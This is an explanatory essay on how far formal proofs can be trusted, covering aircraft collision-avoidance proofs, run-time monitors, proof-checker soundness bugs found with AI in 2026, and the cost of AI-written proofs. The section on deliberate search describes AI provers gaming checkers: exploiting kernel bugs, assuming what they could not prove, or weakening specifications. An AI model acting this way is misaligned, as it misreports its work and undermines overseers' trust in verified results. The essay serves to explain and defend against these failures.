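In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS told the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew descended as TCAS advised. These events broke the assumptions of the later proof, because the Russian pilots did not follow the advice and the aircraft the cargo crew was trying to avoid changed its vertical speed.

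Jeannin and colleagues compared their formulas with development versions of the ACAS X table. They found situations where a pilot could follow the advice exactly and still come too close to the other aircraft. Not all of these were design errors, because the system can change its advice a few seconds later. The researchers therefore worked out when later advice can still make an encounter safe.

The simplified assumptions weaken the safety proof more than these counterexamples. Real aircraft sometimes fly straight and real pilots sometimes react on time, so advice that fails under those conditions needs attention. The proof is weaker evidence because advice that passes may still fail when a pilot reacts late.

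In 2017, Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues relaxed the assumptions with a Coq proof that allows aircraft to turn and to accelerate unpredictably within limits. They used it to evaluate part of the final version of ACAS X. Weaker assumptions cover more real encounters but make it harder to prove any advice safe. If the other aircraft could make any maneuver, no advice would be safe in a close encounter.

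### Monitors that check the assumptions during operation

Engineers can also check whether the assumptions still hold while the machine is running. A run-time monitor is a small program that compares measurements with the model and raises an alarm when they disagree. In 2014 Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer presented ModelPlex, a method for deriving such monitors from a verified model and proving each one correct.

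Let *R*(*s*, *s*′) mean that, according to the model, state *s* can lead to state *s*′ by the time of the next measurement. After each measurement *s*ₖ, the monitor checks:

> *R*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ)

If the system starts in a state that the safety theorem covers and every check succeeds, the theorem applies to the measured states so far. If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback, such as braking a car. The monitor does not need a list of possible causes. A gust of wind or a broken actuator triggers it if either moves the system in a way that the model excludes.

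However, a monitor can compare only what the sensors measure. Some older aircraft transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet. If an aircraft with one of these starts to climb at 25 feet per second, its reported altitude may not change for up to four seconds, a third of the time available in the example above. A monitor can also miss an error if the measurements fit the model. If the echoes from the moon looked like missiles in every respect that the warning system measured, no check against its model would have detected the error.

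A failed check also comes after the system has left the model, when a safe fallback may no longer exist. Mitsch and Platzer's method can give an earlier warning by checking that the system would stay safe until the next measurement, even under the worst expected disturbance. Someone has to choose how large that disturbance can be, which adds a new assumption about the world. The fallback also depends on assumptions, such as that the brakes work. For a leak such as Meltdown, there is no fallback once the attacker has read the secret.

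## Errors in the programs that check proofs

The fourth premise is that the checker accepts only proofs of true statements. If it fails, the theorem may be false even if the other three premises hold. In the first section's invented figures, this premise had the smallest risk of failing, 0.1%. That figure may be fair for engineers who check their own honest proofs. But in 2026 AI systems helped find so many errors in proof checkers that the risk now depends heavily on who or what wrote the proof.

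### Why users can distrust the prover

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. A kernel applies the same idea to proofs. If it accepts only proofs of true statements, its users do not have to trust the person or language model that wrote the proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe AI provers as a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a checker settles each one by calculation. They prove that the only benefit of a better model is that it finds more of the proofs that exist within a given budget. Every proof the checker accepts is correct whatever the model does, but their result assumes that the checker follows its rules without error.

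A single soundness bug can break this guarantee for every statement. If a bug lets a kernel accept both a statement and its negation, the kernel will also accept a proof of any other statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

1. *A* is true, so "*A* or *B*" is true.
2. Not-*A* rules out *A*, so *B* must be true.

Proof assistants have a standard statement called False, which should have no proof. A proof of False, like any contradiction, would let the kernel accept proofs of every other statement, including both "this program never crashes" and "this program always crashes". People who look for soundness bugs therefore try to prove False. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration that used Lean, describes such bugs as rare "but not entirely non-existent".

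A soundness bug does not make earlier theorems false. A proof that never triggers the faulty code is unaffected, and users can recheck their stored proofs once the developers have repaired the kernel.

### Human readers as proof checkers

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against trusting proofs about programs. They said mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the theorem in their own work, not because someone has derived it by formal steps. An error would probably have come to light along the way. A proof about a program never goes through this process, because it is long and dull and concerns only that program, so nobody reads it for interest or builds on it. The three were no more willing to trust a computer that prints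 "VERIFIED".

They were right that people do not read such proofs, but expert readers also miss errors. They missed one in the proof for OCB2, an encryption method that adds a tag to each message, meant to let the recipient detect any tampering. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 with a handwritten security proof, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who gets one suitable message encrypted can forge another that the recipient will accept as genuine. Other researchers soon extended the attack to reading encrypted messages. The next edition of the standard dropped OCB2.

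The error was in one step of the proof. Rogaway relied on a theorem about one of OCB2's components that holds only if nobody uses the component in two different ways with the same setting. OCB2 breaks this condition when it handles the last block of a message. Cryptographers had access to the proof for 14 years without noticing the error. If somebody had written the theorem, including its condition, in a formal language, a kernel would have rejected this step, because applying the theorem would have required a proof that OCB2 meets the condition, and no such proof is possible.

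Readers can also run out of patience. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, 12 referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

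With a machine-checked proof, people read the theorem's statement and the checker instead of the proof. The checker also gets the kind of reuse that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis valued, because the same kernel checks every Lean proof. However, ordinary proofs don't test how the kernel handles unusual input.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

In March 2026 a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

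The result for Lean was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because a search that finds no bugs, like a passed test, cannot show that none remain.

On July 22, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker needs a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file. If such code runs in the same process as the kernel, it can already get a bad proof accepted by cruder means, so the bug added little risk.

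The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which was still unsolved. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the Lean developers' explanation that, for certain nested definitions of data types, Lean's kernel dropped an argument before checking it. The part of Lean that processes ordinary source code would have rejected the faulty definition, but a metaprogram can bypass that part and send definitions straight to the kernel.

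The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel dropped, but it had an unrelated bug, a failure to verify a name elsewhere, and it wrongly accepted the expression that the disproof had in that argument. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

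These two repairs prompted a closer look at the kernel. In August Lean (2026) listed 12 changes to it, including the two from July. Five of them fixed soundness problems and a sixth fixed a possible one. In September Lean (2026) closed three more routes to a proof of False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions.
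- It skipped a safeguard when it could not work out whether an expression was a logical statement, although it should have rejected the expression.
- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, which could corrupt the kernel's data. This is a different fault from the runtime bug that the fuzzing of lean-zip exposed.

Also in September, the security company Trail of Bits published a one-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. For one extreme input, the compiled version of a string function returned a different result from its mathematical definition, which gave a contradiction. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* makes clear that the kernel was not at fault. A proof that relies on compiled code has an extra axiom, so anyone who looks at its list of axioms can see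 that its trusted base includes the compiler.

The developers pushed a repair for the Collatz bug an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported it, and released patched versions of Lean the same day. For the string fault, they merged a repair of the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. However, the string fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, so anyone who found it before it was reported could have exploited it for much longer.

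### From accidental errors to deliberate search

Almost nobody would run into these bugs by accident. Lean's developers say that the three September bugs require a specially constructed input and do not matter to a team that processes only its own source code. Such a team uses the kernel to catch honest mistakes, and a kernel with a few obscure bugs still does this very well.

An AI prover trained to get proofs accepted earns the same reward for a real proof as for an input that the checker wrongly accepts. If such inputs are easier to find than real proofs, training favors them, even if no one intends fraud. Kang and Kim point out that an AI system that searches for exploits runs the same loop as one that searches for proofs. When a checker has a bug, a single search can therefore find either a proof or an exploit.

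The danger is greatest for the hardest theorems. Suppose a prover finds a real proof for a share *t* of its tasks, and exploits a checker bug in a share *u*. Then the share of its accepted proofs that are false is:

> *u* / (*t* + *u*)

With an invented figure of 0.01% for *u*, about 0.02% of the prover's accepted proofs are false if it solves half of a set of textbook exercises, and about 9% are false if it solves 0.1% of a set of famous open problems. If a statement is false, every accepted proof of it exploits an error. Similarly, a vendor whose program has a hidden bug can get a proof that the program is correct only by weakening the specification, adding assumptions or exploiting an error in the checker.

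AI provers already take the easier shortcuts, which don't require a kernel bug. In Philipp's project, the agent told its prover to assume what it could not prove. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites another case, in which Lean accepted 34 of a research swarm's 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a project that ended up with five separate checks against shortcuts and altered statements. One check looks for assumptions that resemble the conclusion, and another fails the build if a proof depends on an unexpected axiom.

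The kernel bugs of 2026 show that AI systems can find such faults when people ask them to. Selsam's reports came from deliberate adversarial testing. After he reported the order-dependent comparisons, an OpenAI agent turned the report into two distinct exploits. It is less clear how often a prover would look for a kernel bug when its task is to prove a theorem. Defenders can use the same ability to search for bugs first, and most of the Lean bugs became public because their finders reported them.

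### Isolated checking and replay

Lean users had seen the problem coming. In a May 2025 discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute described a checker that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs, proofs submitted for prize money and gigantic libraries. He wanted developers to treat any failure of it as seriously as a kernel bug. Lean's comparator tool does much of this. Lean describes the programs it relies on, and together they separate the untrusted code from the check:

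1. The recipient writes the theorem's statement in a file that the prover cannot change.
2. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the machine.
3. An export program writes out the finished proof as plain data.
4. The kernel checks this data in a separate process, which is called a replay. The user can have nanoda check it as well.
5. Comparator confirms that the proved statement matches the recipient's and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

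Isolation stops any attack that depends on running code next to the kernel, such as the one Hulin's bug allowed, but it does not help if the proof data itself triggers an error in the kernel. Lean (2026) confirmed that the Collatz bug could get past comparator, as could one of the other bugs on the August list.

A second kernel is meant to catch these cases. It protects against a fault only if it does not share it, and in 2026 the results were mixed:

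| Fault | Where it was | What still exposed the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug, July | Official kernel, reachable only by code in the same process | Isolated checking with comparator |
| Collatz bug, July | Official kernel | An up-to-date nanoda, but not the week-old version |
| Order-dependent comparisons, September | Official kernel | Nanoda |
| Skipped safeguard, September | Official kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean, another checker |
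| Counter overflow, September | Lean's runtime | Any kernel that does not use this runtime |
| String fault, September | Compiled code outside the kernel | The list of axioms |

### Correlated errors

Let *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for the events that the first and the second checker wrongly accept a certain proof. Then:

> chance that both accept it = *P*(*U*₁) × *P*(*U*₂ given *U*₁)

If two checkers each have a 0.1% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if the second fails in one of every ten cases where the first does, the chance is one in 10,000. These figures are invented too, but the faults in the table show several ways for failures to coincide.

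Copying code from one checker to another can also copy its bugs. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers ported that part from the official kernel. Two teams can also independently make the same mistake or misread the same rule, which may be why nanoda skipped the same safeguard as Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is probably true of most bugs, but the skipped safeguard was an exception only two months before the article. Checkers can also depend on the same software. Lean can no longer be built with older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean accept false results. Any other checker that uses those versions would have the same bugs.

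The Collatz case undermines the calculation more seriously, because the two bugs were unrelated. A proof written in good faith would almost never trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but someone trying to get past both checkers needs only to find one bug in each and an input that triggers both. Success then depends on whether every checker has an undiscovered bug, and after 2026 it would be unwise to assume that any checker is free of them. Each additional checker still makes the search harder, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, so users who rely on a second kernel have to keep both kernels up to date.

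A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that an older soundness proof for Lean's logic no longer applied directly to Lean 4, partly because Lean 4 had added nested data types to the kernel. Two years later, the Collatz bug turned up in the code for these types. Mario Carneiro has since proved parts of a kernel correct in Lean itself, and the work exposed another soundness bug. A verified checker still has a trusted base, which includes the logical assumptions of its proof and the other checker that accepted that proof.

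### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, would, if true, tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At 1,000 lines per working day, reading it would take about 70 years. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of it.

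De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described this situation, but here it involves one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It is also a hard test of the fourth premise, because an AI system wrote much of the proof, the reward for success was large and no reader could spot a trick. A checker with a bug can accept a bogus proof of a true statement, so the fact that most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis does not show that the proof is valid.

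Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions that people should ask about any proof in Lean. On November 21 the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib answered them in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces:

1. *Is the statement right?* Alpöge did not write it. He used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
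2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, confirmed that the library proves exactly this statement.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

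Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of his own checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on an offline machine exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export file. Nanoda accepted the export in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean accepted every file, after Sutherland raised a step limit that five of them had hit. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick that Trail of Bits had used. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

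The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the proof, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the kernel was still replaying the full export on November 22. By then it had accepted every file separately, and the statement may refer to those separate checks.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Each of the older checkers had had at least one soundness bug, going by the 2026 record, so it would not be safe to rely on that argument alone. But the same proof would also have to exploit a bug in every checker, including two with proofs of their own soundness. This is far less likely than a repeat of the Collatz case, which involved two ordinary checkers, one of them out of date. Sutherland put the chance of an error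 at "approximately zero", while James Maynard of Oxford had said, before the joint statement, that he was 98 or 99% certain. Maynard also warned, in a press report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, that people have to make sure Lean has verified what they want it to prove.

A graduate student, Jennifer Nielsen, has claimed since the day of the announcement that the proof has a fatal flaw. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, reports that experts still consider the proof correct.

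Other critics object that the proof is not well understood. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires more than a computer check. The proof must be suitably published, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis defended much the same process in 1979.

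## The cost of proofs before and after AI provers

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could run to 17 million lines because Claude wrote much of it. The software proofs that people wrote by hand were far shorter, but most projects still couldn't afford them. AI systems have cut this cost sharply since 2025, so many more programs can now have a proof. But people still have to decide what to prove, and AI has not made that nearly as cheap.

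### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The developers of seL4 reported in 2009 that they had spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the operating-system kernel and about 20 person-years verifying it. A person-year is one person's work for a year, so Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* is wrong to suggest that the project lasted two decades. The proof had about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the developers expected a second kernel of this kind to need only about six. By their own later comparison, seL4 cost under $400 per line of code in total, while a conventional kernel with a high security certificate costs about $1,000.

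CompCert took less effort than seL4. Xavier Leroy, its main developer, reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 14% of those lines defined the compiler and 76% proved it correct, or about five lines of proof per line of compiler. The ratio is lower than seL4's partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in Rocq's own language, which has none of the pointers and manual memory management that complicate proofs about C. By the time CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines, it had taken about six person-years in total.

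In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues looked for a way to predict the length of a proof before anyone writes it. They analyzed 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from seL4 and two other large verification projects. They measured each statement by counting the definitions needed to spell it out in full, and found that proofs grow roughly with the square of that number:

> length of proof ≈ *a* × (size of statement)²

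The factor *a* differs between projects. A statement twice as large needs a proof about four times as long.

A likely explanation is that developers have to prove that every operation in a system preserves every condition the system must never violate. An operating-system kernel with 20 operations and 30 such conditions would need 600 proofs. If both numbers doubled, it would need 2,400.

AI has not removed this growth. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Its first version had 4,400 lines of C and 194,000 lines of Lean, or about 45 to 1. The current version has 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, or about 75 to 1, and the proof grew fastest where the developers added optimizations. The total includes separate proofs for two kinds of processor, RISC-V and x86-64, so neither proof alone reaches that ratio.

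### Keeping a proof up to date

The first proof is only part of the cost, because most software changes. seL4's developers recorded what several changes cost them during the original project:

- A new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.
- Interrupts and memory management for ARM processors took several months to design and write, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
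- Reply capabilities, which are single-use tokens for answering a request, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify.

The reply capabilities took so much proof work because they broke conditions that proofs about other parts of the kernel relied on. The same thing happened years later with time protection, when a small addition to the model made hundreds of existing proofs fail. Estimates of re-verification effort based on the number of changed lines can therefore be badly wrong.

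A proof can also stop working even if the program hasn't changed. Many proofs leave steps to automatic search, and a new version of a proof assistant or solver may search in a different order and fail to find a proof. The theorem is still true, but the current tools no longer confirm it. The team can keep using the old version, but that also keeps any soundness bugs the new version fixes.

Proofs about compiled code are especially sensitive to change. A new release of the program, or even a new version of the compiler, produces different machine instructions, and the old theorem doesn't apply to them. SafeJIT's developers separately compile each function that generates code, so that a change to one function mostly requires rechecking that function's proof.

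AI agents may reduce these costs. Microsoft engineers are rewriting the cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and verifying it in Lean while adding optimizations for particular processors. According to slides from Lean, the proofs adapt to the rewrites, and Son Ho of the SymCrypt team claims, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." *CompCert4Lean* suggests that an agent could add an optimization and the proof it needs to a verified compiler.

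The quality of the proofs will affect how easily people can maintain them. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of AI-assisted proofs about economics and computation, describes its own code as bloated and messier than a human project's would be. Other AI-written proofs are tidier. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) compares an agent's proofs about curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library in Rust, with human-written proofs of the same specifications. For the 813 lemmas in both versions, the median proof was 12 lines long in the agent's version and 17 in the human one. Large AI-written proofs are too new for anyone to know how much work they will take to maintain over the years.

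### How AI provers improved

In 2025 AI systems were far worse at writing proofs than at writing code or specifications. Zhe Ye and colleagues published Verina that year, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs. In the vericoding benchmark, released a few months later, language models received a specification and had to write the code and its proof. They succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, a language in which a solver does most of the proving.

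Practitioners had similar experiences. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, was surprised at how many complex proof steps Claude Code could complete, though it still needed a human project manager.

By 2026 AI systems could verify entire small programs. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build verified software from several connected modules. In one task, GPT-5.5 proved that a program for managing blockchain deposits met all 79 of its specifications. The proof had 6,052 lines, more than half of them in 99 helper theorems the model devised. This is evidence that AI can write proofs, but not that it can write specifications, because the task was translated from a program that people had already specified and verified in Dafny.

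An agent might also make its task easier by weakening the specification. In the curve25519-dalek experiment, the researchers ruled this out by comparing all 118 source files with the human version. The agent had not changed any preconditions or postconditions, or redefined any of the terms used in them.

University researchers independent of the large AI companies have published more detailed cost figures. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Accord, a system in which AI agents write both specifications and proofs for C libraries. They tested it on the 25 functions of an implementation of SHA-256, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. For comparison, they gave the task to an ordinary coding agent, once without further help and once with an instruction to keep working toward its goal. All three setups used GLM-5.3-Flash, an inexpensive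 model.

| Method | Functions proved | Lines of Rocq | Hours | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 11 of 25 | 859 | 6 | 0.2 billion |
| Coding agent with a lasting goal | 19 of 25 | 2,199 | 100 | 1.9 billion |
| Accord | 25 of 25 | 44,391 | 215 | 15.0 billion |

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and AI companies charge by the token. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the complete proof would cost $15,000, or $600 per function. Accord also needed 7.3 hours of human review. The researchers ran each method only once because of the cost, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. They also found defects in the specifications that the ordinary agents wrote, so the first two rows overstate what those agents achieved.

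### Fuzz tests as specifications

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in verification, published a much larger project that largely avoided the work of deciding what to prove. They took existing fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and had Claude turn them into formal specifications. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that receives a string of bytes and passes it to a library in a fixed way. One entry point might treat the bytes as an image and decode it. A fuzzer runs this code on millions of inputs, while a proof covers all inputs up to a size limit.

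Li and colleagues give the exact property. Anthropic and Theorem proved the following for 239 entry points in 123 libraries:

> For every input *d* smaller than 64 MB: the test, run on *d*, exits normally.

To exit normally, the test must meet all the conditions, called assertions, that its developer wrote into it. It also must not crash in a way that would be reported by AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't, for example by reading past the end of an array.

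The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the test. A decoder that always returned a black picture would pass a test that only decodes an image. If a test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the proof also covers that equality.

The theorem also covers only the sequence of calls in the test. Li and colleagues found a fault elsewhere that shows why this matters. It was in openHiTLS, a cryptographic library, in the code for a digital signature method called SLH-DSA. The code was safe if a program first chose the algorithm and then supplied random data:

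1. Choosing the algorithm set the required length of the random data to 16 bytes.
2. The library then accepted random data only if it had that length.

In the opposite order, the required length was still zero, so the library accepted an empty block of data. Choosing the algorithm afterwards raised the length to 16, and the library later read 16 bytes from the empty block. Neither a test that makes the calls in the safe order nor a proof about that test would reveal the fault. The reviewer noticed it because Accord's specification required the safe order for no apparent reason.

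The proofs in Anthropic's project average about 1.5 million lines per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody could read that much, so trust in them depends entirely on Rocq's check. Earlier the same year, researchers had found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, also using Claude.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The examples include:

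- a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files
- a logic error that let someone get around a restriction on loading files

The image decoder shows proof's advantage over fuzzing most clearly. Fuzzers mostly try short inputs, because these run faster, so they would rarely find a fault that needs a 64 MB input. Claude repaired the faults and proved the property for the repaired code. The repairs help everyone who uses the libraries, whether or not the proof applies to their machine.

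The proofs cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and combined with all their libraries into one file. The machine model includes a mathematical description of Linux. Most phones and servers use Arm or x86 processors, and many programs run several threads at once, so for most users the proofs do not cover the code they run, even if it comes from the same source.

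Others have also covered many functions by proving a simple property of each. In a contest to verify Rust's standard library, volunteers at first wrote a specification for each function by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that this work leveled off around October 2025 after covering only a small fraction of the library. A team at Amazon Web Services then built Autoharness, which finds every suitable function and generates a task to check it for arbitrary inputs. This brought in about ten times as many functions. As with the fuzz tests, nobody had to describe what each function should compute.

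### AlphaProof Code and the Signal library

Google DeepMind did write new specifications. On November 10, 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced AlphaProof Code in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026). This system of AI agents had verified part of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), and Kohli and Chaudhuri call it the first verified implementation of a widely deployed protocol of this kind.

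The work had four main parts:

1. The agents wrote a machine model in Lean. It describes AArch64, the instruction set of most phones, and the way Linux runs a program.
2. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification before the proving started.
3. The agents wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware reports about 1.2 million lines on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million on the machine code.
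4. The agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for people to review.

The published line counts differ. The summary of DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million lines", while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) cites about 6.5 million from the technical paper. The two figures may cover different parts of the proof.

DeepMind proved two kinds of theorem. In the first, the attacker can run any program that finishes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The theorems show that such an attacker has almost no chance of success if the underlying cryptographic methods are secure. They cover four goals:

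- Confidentiality: only the intended recipient can read a message.
- Authenticity: nobody else can forge or alter one.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot decrypt earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: the conversation becomes private again after an attacker who had stolen the keys loses access.

The second kind assumes that encryption is unbreakable without the key, much as Lowe did in his analysis of the Needham–Schroeder protocol. With this simpler model, DeepMind proved that the first exchange of keys stays secret even from an attacker who later has a quantum computer. The guarantee against quantum computers is therefore narrower than the one against ordinary computers. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that users' proof of identity in this exchange still depends on older cryptography, which a quantum computer could break.

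DeepMind verified a small command-line tool that is linked with libsignal and handles conversations between two people. The proof excludes key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though every theorem is true. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic functions are correct. Proofs like those for HACL* could cover some of these functions. The proof doesn't cover the Signal app, so a malicious version could copy messages before encrypting them. ETV Bharat claimed in a headline that DeepMind proved WhatsApp's encryption works, but the proof concerns a program built from Signal's library.

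DeepMind tested its specifications by restoring two bugs that Signal had fixed. For each faulty program, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that it violates a security theorem. This is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, but like any test with known faults, it shows little about requirements nobody thought of.

The agents found no new vulnerabilities in libsignal. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report, says that the project went faster because Signal had already verified parts of its code. DeepMind did not disclose what the project cost, so it is hard to compare the four weeks with the 20 person-years for seL4. DeepMind's paper has nine authors, and if all of them worked full time for the four weeks, the total would be about eight person-months. That estimate excludes the agents' computing costs, and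 seL4's developers had to build many of their tools from scratch.

### Reading the trusted lines

According to EconoTimes, the Signal proof relies on about 26,000 lines that Lean cannot check against anything else. These lines contain the security specifications and the description of AArch64. As a share of the proof, they come to:

> 26,000 / 6,500,000 = 0.4%

A reviewer therefore needs to read only one of every 250 lines and, as with the proof about seL4's binary, does not have to trust the compiler.

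However, 26,000 lines is three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009, and more than 30 times the length of the early HACL* specification. At 1,000 lines per working day, one person would need 26 days to read them, which is longer than the whole project took. That pace is optimistic, because a single wrong symbol can change a theorem. At 200 lines a day, the reading would take about six months.

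Few people could review all of it. To check the description of the processor, a reviewer has to know Arm's documentation in detail, though they can also run the same instructions on a real chip and compare the results. The definition of forward secrecy can't be tested this way, so a cryptographer who can read Lean has to check it. Later projects can reuse the processor description once someone has checked it, so they may have fewer new lines to review.

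The flagged material adds to the work. If the 1% refers to all 6.5 million lines, that is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the size of the trusted part. AI agents selected these lines and could have missed something important, such as a misleading definition.

### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

DeepMind's researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." They wrote in their paper, which Tom's Hardware quotes, that most of their own effort went into specifications.

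Other projects have had errors in their statements that Lean could not detect. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), an AI system wrote a protocol in which Alice and Bob compute a shared key from both of their secret strings. Neither has the other's string, so they could not carry out the protocol. Lean can still prove theorems about it, and only human reviewers noticed the problem. *CompCert4Lean* warns that Lean may likewise accept a correct proof of a statement whose meaning changed in translation.

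Subject experts cannot always do this review. EconCSLib's author could not easily tell whether a Lean statement about Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options while learning about them, matched the usual meaning.

Li and colleagues' results show that proving and specifying are hard to separate. One of their examples is a C function that counts the elements of a list. The first specification required the correct count for every list. The proof failed because the counter overflows if the list has more than 2,147,483,647 elements. This exposed an error in the specification, which had to be changed to exclude such lists.

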